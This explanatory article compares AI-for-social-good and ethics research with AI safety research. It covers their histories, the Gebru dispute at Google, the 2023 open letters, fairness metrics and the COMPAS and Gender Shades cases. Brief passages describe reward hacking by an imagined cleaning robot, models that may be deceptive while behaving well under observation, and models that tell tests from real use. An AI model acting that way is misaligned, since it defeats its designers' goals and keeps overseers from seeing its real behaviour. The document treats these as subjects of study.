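# AI research for social good compared with AI safety research

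## What is AI research for social good, and what is AI safety research?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) for social good is a loose family of work that tries to make AI serve the public. It has four main traditions. Researchers in three of them (fairness, accountability and participatory design) study the harm and injustice that AI systems cause, and these three are together usually called AI ethics research. Researchers in the fourth, called "AI for social good", build systems meant to help with public problems such as disease, poverty or the loss of wildlife. AI safety research is a separate field, or at least a separately named one. It aims to prevent serious harm from highly capable AI systems, whether the harm comes from a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend, from someone misusing it, or from people losing control of it.

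### How a system is made, and where harm gets in

Developers build modern AI systems with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written for the task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant method, deep learning. Data pass through layers of small processing units, and the connections between the units have adjustable strengths, called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. An image model may well learn to detect edges in its early layers and faces in its later ones without a programmer telling it to.

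Developers build a large chatbot in several stages. They first gather and clean text, pictures and sound from across the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, the model learns broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises the rest. Before release, engineers connect the model to filters, a chat window and perhaps web access. The process is shorter for a program that scores job applicants. Someone picks a set of past applicants, decides what to record about them and which outcome to predict, fits a model, tests it on cases held back for that purpose, and sets the minimum score for an interview.

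Harm can arise at any of these points, and the remedy depends on which one. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects more photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her co-worker has a model that rates women as less suitable for jobs. Collecting more data on women doesn't help him, because his model predicts the ratings that human assessors gave to candidates, not the candidates' ability, and more ratings from the same assessors repeat their prejudice.

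The smile detector had a fault in its data. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, is a real case of this. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from countries such as Pakistan or India. The hiring model had a fault in its objective, the goal it was trained to meet. Crime prediction can have the same fault, since arrests are only a stand-in for crimes. The model itself can also be at fault, as when developers fit a single medical model to men and women in whom the same illness looks different. Even a sound model can do harm in deployment, for example if a judge reads something into a defendant's risk score that its designers never meant.

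The institution around an AI system can also contribute to accidents. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator on board was distracted by a phone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) highlights the findings of the American accident investigators. They found that Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but "rarely did so", and they blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". If they were right, a better pedestrian detector would have solved only part of the problem.

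### The four social-good traditions

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people or groups justly, and its researchers often start by comparing error rates between groups. A standard example of unfairness is a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients, a case that Silva (2026) cites in *Whose Safety?* as one of the founding cases of AI ethics. Suresh and Guttag describe a search engine that showed advertisements about criminal records more often when users searched for African American names. The stereotype in these advertisements does *representational* harm even if nobody loses a loan. If the advertisements also lead lenders to turn people away, they do *allocative* harm, which means that someone loses a resource or an opportunity. Most mathematical definitions of fairness deal with allocative harm, probably because decisions are easier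 to count than demeaning portrayals.

Accountability researchers ask who must answer for a system and how outsiders can check it. Their best-known tools are algorithmic audits and disclosure documents, such as datasheets for datasets and model cards. An audit is a structured examination of a system's behaviour, documents or effects against a stated standard. Accountability also depends on the law. Netflix once released customers' film ratings for a public contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe point out that the subscribers had a case because American law is unusually strict about protecting video records. No comparable law covers screen addiction, and they say complaints about it have yet to change company decisions in any meaningful way.

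In participatory design, the people a system affects share in decisions about it, including what it should do in the first place. For example, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, in 2018. That figure is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether 5% of the pictures in an image search for "CEO" should show women. Suresh and Guttag would have a range of stakeholders, including affected members of society, weigh the possible harms. Google has since raised the share of women in its results, and a participatory designer would want to know who took part in that choice. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 ethics and safety papers and found almost no participatory work on the safety side.

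Research on AI for social good focuses on the good AI might do rather than the harm it does. Its practitioners ask whether a system improves health, income or the environment compared with what people would manage without it. This test is harder to pass than it sounds. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a system to advise cancer doctors. It was based on IBM's Watson, a commercial product, but was aimed at this kind of public need. According to Raji and Dobbe, privacy law kept the project from using patient records, so the system relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. When a new drug changed lung cancer treatment after trials in 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, those four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project closed without any physician trusting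 the tool with a real patient. IBM's genomics product did much better, which Raji and Dobbe attribute to genetic data being structured and consistently recorded, and so well suited to machine learning.

### AI safety research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, gave AI safety a technical agenda. It deals with accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful results that nobody expected. The paper sets out five problems and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

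Two of the problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. *Negative side effects* are damage to things the objective leaves out, as when the robot knocks over a vase to cross the room faster. *Reward hacking* means scoring well while defeating the objective's purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. *Scalable oversight* concerns objectives that are impractical to check often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask about every object. The other two problems arise from the learning process. *Safe exploration* means trying things out while avoiding disastrous actions, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* means behaving sensibly somewhere new, since habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

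None of these problems has an easy fix, as side effects show. Subtracting the distance between the room's present and initial states from the robot's reward would discourage side effects, but it would also teach the robot to resist every change, including those that other people make. A better penalty compares the future under the robot's plan with the future if it had done nothing. Someone then has to define "nothing", which is hard because stopping suddenly may be dangerous for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

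Raji and Dobbe compared three of the five problems with real failures, including the Tempe crash and the Watson project, and concluded that the list puts too much weight on the developer's control of the machine and too little on the people and organisations around it. They chose a handful of cases to fit the definitions, so the paper does not show how often such failures happen, but its account of what the 2016 agenda leaves out is still hard to dismiss.

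The agenda is now ten years old, and language models have replaced the cleaning robot as its main example. Much of today's work is on *alignment*, which means making a system pursue the goals and values people intend. In the standard training method, people compare a model's outputs, and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. This is useful because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?*, judging an answer to a complex language task is already easier than writing a good one. The method stops working when people can no longer judge the answers, which is the oversight problem from 2016. One proposal is debate, in which a model defends its answer against a challenger, often a copy of itself, and a human picks the winner.

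Interpretability researchers trace the computations inside a model between input and output, because a model that behaves well under observation might be deceptive, and its behaviour alone would not reveal this. Other researchers test models from outside. Some measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can give instructions for making a chemical weapon, and some do *red-teaming*, in which they play a malicious user. Such testing has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

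Governance, the least technical line of work, covers the rules and commitments under which companies build these systems. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. The frameworks focus on *catastrophic risk*, the possibility of death or loss of human control on a very large scale. Existential risk is the extreme case. Silva objects that most of the frameworks have no threshold at which racial discrimination would require a company to act, though she credits Nvidia and Cohere with covering discrimination in some form.

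### Where each side comes from

Fairness research draws heavily on anti-discrimination law. Under American law, a rule can discriminate unintentionally if it disadvantages one group much more than another, and fairness researchers look for much the same thing in algorithms. Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when trade unions and sympathetic computer scientists tried to give workers a say in the computer systems their employers were introducing. Science and technology studies is the social study of how technologies come about and whom they serve. AI ethics adopted its practice of treating a system as *sociotechnical*, which means considering the technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports that ethics and safety both took shape as fields from the mid-2010s, and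 that ethics gained momentum as deployed systems began to do visible, documented harm.

Histories of AI safety usually start with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarizes the argument of Bostrom, a philosopher, that an intelligence far beyond the human could turn out so well or so badly that research on its goals has to come first. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will cause human extinction. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, took up AI safety as a cause. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the community that grew up around these ideas from the early 2000s, including its web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions.

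Some researchers dispute this account of the field's origins. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which is ordinary reliability engineering. They see AI safety as a continuation of safety work in fields like aviation and medicine. Their method accounts for some of the result. They searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and they left out the forums where Yudkowsky's readers do much of their arguing. The review shows that a large body of safety research does not depend on concern about existential risk, but it offers little evidence about what motivates the people who call themselves the AI safety community. The 2016 agenda fits neither account completely. Amodei and colleagues assigned Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes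 to a "futurist community" distinct from their own, and wrote that discussing accidents does not require invoking extreme scenarios. But they also acknowledged that Yudkowsky's institute had already studied a few of the same problems.

### Why the names are contested

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, criticize nearly every term used for the two sides. "Ethics" doesn't distinguish one side from the other, because concern for future generations is also an ethical position. "Safety" is too broad a name for preventing extinction, because biased policing also threatens the safety of the people it affects. "Long term" is a poor description of the safety side's worries if loss of control could do serious damage within a decade.

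Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a broader definition, under which a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. How a field is defined affects which researchers read each other's work, who gets funding and whom governments invite to speak. But a term that covers all work on reducing harm from AI would no longer distinguish concerns about misaligned goals and loss of control, and people who work on those would soon need another term.

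The boundary between the two fields keeps changing. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel. Silva used a language model to sort conference papers into ethics, safety and other classes, and describes the definitions given to the model as the study's main design decision.

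"Ethics" and "safety" work tolerably well as names for two communities that have separate reading lists and have quarrelled in public. FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, is a main venue of the ethics community, while safety researchers publish much of their work directly online. But the names are a poor guide to what any one person works on or believes. Bristow and colleagues list questions that divide people within each camp as well as across the two, such as whether intelligence is measurable and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. Among authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields.

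## How did the two become rival camps?

In 2014 few people worked in either field, and those who did had little reason to meet. That December Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran a one-day workshop in Montreal on fairness, accountability and transparency, as part of the main machine-learning conference. According to the workshop's announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they were responding to a White House review of "big data", which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally. They asked how to remove bias from a classifier while keeping it accurate, and whether anyone had a practical way to check whether an existing classifier complied with a policy. According to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), Hardt found that colleagues mostly thought humans were biased and algorithms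 weren't. The blogger mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), was delighted that the workshop happened at all. When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else who was interested.

The workshop grew quickly, and by 2016 it filled a hall at New York University's law school. Regulators from Washington and Brussels came to listen, though most speakers still treated fairness as something to define mathematically. In February 2018 this workshop and several like it led to a full conference, FAT*, which was renamed FAccT after the 2020 meeting. Its organisers expected more than 450 people at the first conference, and the programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers. The MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook helped pay for it.

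Safety researchers were building their own institutions in the same years, mostly with different people and funders. The physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped start the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research grants the next year. Musk also helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015. Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and both OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, soon had safety teams. In 2017 FLI gathered AI researchers and entrepreneurs at Asilomar in California, where they endorsed principles that included planning for catastrophic and existential risks.

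At least one venue was open to both camps. The first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) met in New Orleans in February 2018, three weeks before FAT*. The first AIES proceedings include a method for removing unwanted bias from a trained model, and in 2022 AIES published a paper on how present-day AI could contribute to existential risk. Corporate money also moved between the camps, since DeepMind was among the sponsors of the 2019 fairness conference.

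The fields were separate but hardly hostile, though there was already some irritation. Timnit Gebru, then a doctoral student in computer vision at Stanford, went to AI's top conference in 2016 and counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees. Afterwards she wrote on Facebook that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world.

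### Three attempts to prevent a split

In a short 2019 article, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned against a division between two camps, one concerned with privacy and bias and the other with the risks of far more capable systems. They argued that the division was a mistake because today's problems can grow into very large ones, and rules adopted now will shape what governments can do later. A researcher who thinks about only one period may therefore choose remedies that do damage in the other.

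In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, presented at AIES in 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate choices. A researcher can study present or future capabilities, immediate or distant effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and harms of every size or only extreme ones. Neither label fits research on how today's face recognition might keep a dictatorship in power for generations, for example, because it concerns a present capability with distant, extreme effects. The paper suggested that if researchers stated their priorities on these four scales, they would find collaborators they hadn't noticed.

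Early in 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made the most practical proposal, which was that the two groups cooperate on selected policies both had reason to support and leave their deeper disagreement alone. They borrowed the idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement* from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such an agreement, people accept the same decision for different reasons, as when two judges reach the same verdict from different theories of law.

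These three papers are sensible, but they had little effect on the quarrel. They treat the gap mainly as a confusion about time, or as a difference of theory that colleagues can set aside. But in the complaints that Bristow and colleagues collected from the ethics side, critics accuse safety researchers of being a closed group of privileged people, serving a suspect ideology and having conflicts of interest. Better categories don't address those charges. Bristow and colleagues also think the two sides differ at root over how likely uncontrollable AI is, a disagreement that Prunkl and Whittlestone's scale of certainty can describe but not settle. It probably didn't help that several of the people trying to reconcile the two sides worked at institutes concerned with existential risk, since a sceptic could see their proposals as coming from the other camp.

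### "Stochastic Parrots" and the departures from Google

A quarrel with Google did the most to harden AI ethics researchers, and it had little to do with AI safety. Margaret Mitchell formed a small Ethical AI team at the company in late 2017, and Gebru joined as its co-leader in September 2018. They brought in sociologists and anthropologists, and began to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. In September 2020, Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models. Bender hadn't, so they wrote a paper together.

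In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier work and asked whether language models had become too big. Google's BERT had 340 million weights in 2019, and the company's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion by 2021. One estimate put the emissions from training a single model, including an automated search for its best design, at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and her colleagues asked why people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

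The paper's second concern was the training text. Who writes on the web and which pages survive filtering both skew a collection of web pages, even though its size makes it look representative. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2 from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Another collection's developers removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", most of them sexual. This removes pornography, but also pages that gay and transgender people write for one another. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to budget for documentation from the start and to collect only as much text as they could document.

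The title comes from the third argument, that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The model learns to predict strings of words from training data that contain only the form of language, without the meaning, so its output is a patchwork of likely sequences. Human readers supply the sense themselves, which makes them too trusting. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after automatic translation turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper also made two points that a safety researcher might have made, warning that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment boards with fake sympathisers and suggesting watermarks to make synthetic text detectable.

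The paper's doubts about whether larger models would lead to progress look much less convincing now, given what later models can do. Its argument about meaning concerned models trained only to predict text, whereas today's chatbots also go through post-training. Its points about undocumented data and misplaced trust don't depend on either claim and hold up much better.

In November 2020, by Simonite's account, a Google executive named Megan Kacholia told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, then read her a list of objections that he had orders not to send her. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google would say who had reviewed the work and would set up a more open process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was settled. She also emailed an internal mailing list for women at the company, telling them to stop writing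 diversity documents because "there is zero accountability". Google ended her employment on 2 December, before she had set a departure date, and cited that email.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed that email and one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division. Dean wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer work on efficient models and on reducing bias. He also wrote that Google had accepted Gebru's resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her.

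Dean's scholarly objections seem weak as grounds for retraction. Authors normally fix missing citations by adding them, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper. But Simonite could not establish who decided to block it, or why, and colleagues offered him explanations ranging from commercial fear to a turf war with other "responsible AI" teams. Gebru had also clashed with managers over the treatment of women and Black staff. The evidence is more complicated than the account in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), in which Google fired her for writing the paper.

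MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal. Mitchell ran a script to collect notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory, and Google suspended her in January. It fired her on 19 February 2021, saying she had taken confidential documents. She appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

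The effects spread beyond one team. FAccT's organisers dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a Canadian researcher, turned down $60,000 from the company. Samy Bengio left for Apple. Deborah Raji, who later critiqued the 2016 safety agenda, told Simonite that people had hoped the companies would regulate themselves from within, but that everyone now knew "true accountability needs to come from the outside".

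On 2 December 2021, a year after her exit from Google, Gebru launched the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021) put the initial budget at $3.7 million. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), Gebru complained that people had raised AI "to a superhuman level", so that it seemed inevitable and beyond control. She wanted research that started from communities instead. Earlier that year, when ethics researchers had just learned to distrust the big laboratories, a group including some of the best-known safety researchers had founded a new one, Anthropic, to build large models themselves. They had left OpenAI partly over safety.

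### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and an argument among specialists became front-page news. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and published on the 28th, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they wouldn't. The letter asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and called for new regulators, liability for harm, watermarking and public money for safety research.

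FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. Bengio, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and it eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, though a few early ones were fake. Fortune (2023) could get no comment from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google, three of the companies with most to lose from a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because, unlike most critics, he thought the letter asked for too little. His essay in *Time* called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

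The first work the letter cited as evidence of "profound risks to society and humanity" was "Stochastic Parrots". Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". On 31 March all four listed authors replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They traced the letter to what they called the dangerous ideology of *longtermism*, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and take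 responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people affected to have a say, such as gig workers and the workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs.

They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed exploited workers and stolen data, synthetic media, and the concentration of power. This criticism is only partly fair. The letter does warn of machines flooding "our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and says that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. But it doesn't mention the workers or the data, and the words "bias" and "discrimination" don't appear in it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), first published three days after the letter and on the same day as the reply, named both as harms that "merit work to solve" and said that present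 and future risks were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

Both sides wanted watermarking, and Gebru and colleagues wrote that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations. This was close to the agreement Stix and Maas had in mind, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. The agreement failed because the critics objected to the letter's reasons. They thought that signing, or even staying quiet, would support an account of AI that made the companies look more powerful and less accountable.

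Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. When CNN asked him about Gebru, he said that her concerns were less "existentially serious" than his. Her supporters found this hard to accept from a man who had been at Google when it pushed her out.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). More than 350 people signed at first, among them Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman and Hassabis had not signed the pause letter, but this statement was much easier for them to support because it didn't ask anyone to stop anything. Its brevity also attracted people from well outside the field, such as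 the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Gebru, Bender and Mitchell did not sign. The signatures of two leading laboratories' heads did not reassure critics who already suspected that talk of extinction suited the companies, and the *distraction argument*, that such talk draws attention away from present harms, became the standard reply.

In the autumn, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divided the debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" worried about present harms, and "warriors" who spoke of national security. The essay sided with the reformers but said that a civilisation should be able to work on more than one problem at a time. Some cooperation continued, and in October FLI and the youth organisation Encode Justice jointly called for three American policies to address both current and future harms.

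The British government then chose the risks of the most capable "frontier" models as the subject of the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, and critics of the extinction debate such as the AI Now Institute attended. Even so, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other organisations signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They said it favoured speculative risks and the companies that built the models, and left out the workers and communities that AI affected most. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a similar point in London on the first day, asking whether it isn't existential for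 an old man when a faulty algorithm cuts off his health care.

The Bletchley summit brought government funding to work labeled "safety". Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, the United States announced a similar institute, and the governments present asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

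## How do fairness researchers detect and measure unfair treatment?

The researchers who met in Montreal in 2014 wanted a practical way to check whether a classifier complied with a policy. Researchers now have many such checks. Some compare a system's decisions about real people with what those people later did, group by group. Others give the system pairs of invented cases that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. For both kinds of check, researchers must first define equal treatment numerically. There are several reasonable definitions, and in most real situations no system can satisfy them all.

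### Three definitions of a fair prediction

Suppose a tool gives each defendant a risk score and flags everyone above some threshold as likely to be arrested again. S is the score, and Y is 1 if police arrest the person again and 0 if they don't. P(X | Z) means the share of people fitting Z who also fit X.

*Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, holds when the tool flags the same share of each group:

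P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

*Equalised odds* holds when the tool makes both kinds of mistake equally often in each group. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless people it flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of true cases it misses:

P(flagged | Y = 0, group A) = P(flagged | Y = 0, group B)

P(not flagged | Y = 1, group A) = P(not flagged | Y = 1, group B)

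*Calibration* holds when a given score means the same thing whoever receives it:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B), for every score s

*Predictive parity* is related to calibration but simpler, and it applies only to people who score above the threshold. It requires each group to have the same *precision*, or positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who turn out to be true cases.

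Each definition of fairness corresponds to a complaint that someone might make. A defendant who will never offend again cares about the false positive rate. A judge wants a score of 8 to mean the same for every defendant, which is calibration. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks demographic parity suits hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal shares, but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

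### Why the definitions conflict

The conflict follows from counting. Take a group of N people in which a share p are true cases. This share is the *base rate*. The tool catches all the true cases except those it misses, so the number of correct flags is

TP = N × p × (1 − FNR)

Precision is correct flags divided by all flags, or PPV = TP/(TP + FP), where FP is the number of wrong flags. Rearranged, that gives

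FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of harmless people, N × (1 − p). Putting the pieces together, N cancels and leaves the formula Chouldechova uses:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the second and third brackets are the same for both. The first bracket depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too.

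Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, the tool has a precision of 80% and misses 20% of true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 40 | 16 |
| True cases missed | 10 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| Harmless people | 50 | 80 |
| Harmless people flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Total flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Precision | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
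| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B, although the same share of flags is correct in both groups. The designer can remove that gap only by giving up something else. Flagging 12 more harmless people in group B would raise its false positive rate to 20%, but half of the flags in that group would then be wrong. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its precision would mean catching only 10 of its 50 true cases. Demographic parity would require flagging 50 people in group B, to match group A, and at least 30 of them would be harmless because the group has only 20 true cases.

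Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for scores, without any threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They use a strict form of calibration, in which 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 are true cases, and likewise for every other score. The scores in a group then add up to its number of true cases, so the average score equals the group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of harmless people and y the average score of true cases, and require both to be the same in each group. Then (1 − p)x + py = p for every group. Any given x and y satisfy this equation for just one value of p, unless x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool never makes a mistake. So unless prediction is perfect, groups with different base rates cannot have calibrated scores and also share the same x and y.

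### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs came out of an argument about COMPAS, a questionnaire-based risk score sold by a company called Northpointe. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score above "low" as a flag.

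COMPAS flagged 45% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again, compared with 23% of the white defendants who were not. But it rated 48% of white reoffenders low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. Northpointe replied that its tool satisfied predictive parity, and ProPublica's own figures nearly support this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Another group of critics showed that the scores were well calibrated.

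Chouldechova's formula explains how both sides could be right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal miss rates, those base rates would make a Black defendant who didn't reoffend about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as a white defendant who didn't. The actual ratio was 1.9, so most of the gap is what one would expect from any imperfect tool that satisfies Northpointe's definition. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold too low, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at a higher threshold as well.

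The gap can still cause harm even though it is predictable. Chouldechova considers a case where flagged people receive the maximum penalty and everyone else receives the minimum. The average difference in penalty between two groups is then the difference in their flag rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a flag added two years to a sentence, ProPublica's false positive rates would mean that Black defendants who never reoffended received sentences averaging five months longer than those of white defendants who never reoffended.

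The base rates are also open to doubt because they count arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded rates will differ more than the behaviour does. When preparing the data, ProPublica also mistakenly applied its two-year cut-off only to people who had not reoffended. Barenstein (2019) calculates in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

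### Gender Shades and the health-care algorithm

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, tried commercial face-analysis systems on her own face. Some didn't detect it and others labelled it male, according to the lab's *Gender Shades*. The standard test collections contained too many lighter-skinned men to show how common these errors were. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore built their own collection for *Gender Shades*, a paper at the first FAT* conference. They gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin into six types. Then they had three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, classify each face as male or female.

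MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems* reports error rates for three commercial systems that classify gender from photos of faces. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%. For women with the darkest skin type, two of the systems were wrong more than 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden much of this, and so would separate figures for men and women and for light and dark skin. Testing combinations of characteristics became standard practice partly because of the study, and a follow-up audit found that the companies had reduced their errors.

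Gender Shades does not establish why the products failed. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes experiments by other researchers in which skin type by itself had very little effect on gender classification, so some other difference between the groups of faces may be responsible. Police use the technology to recognise whose face it is, which is a different task from labelling a face male or female. Gender Shades is good evidence that a product with high average accuracy can fail badly for one group, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular arrest.

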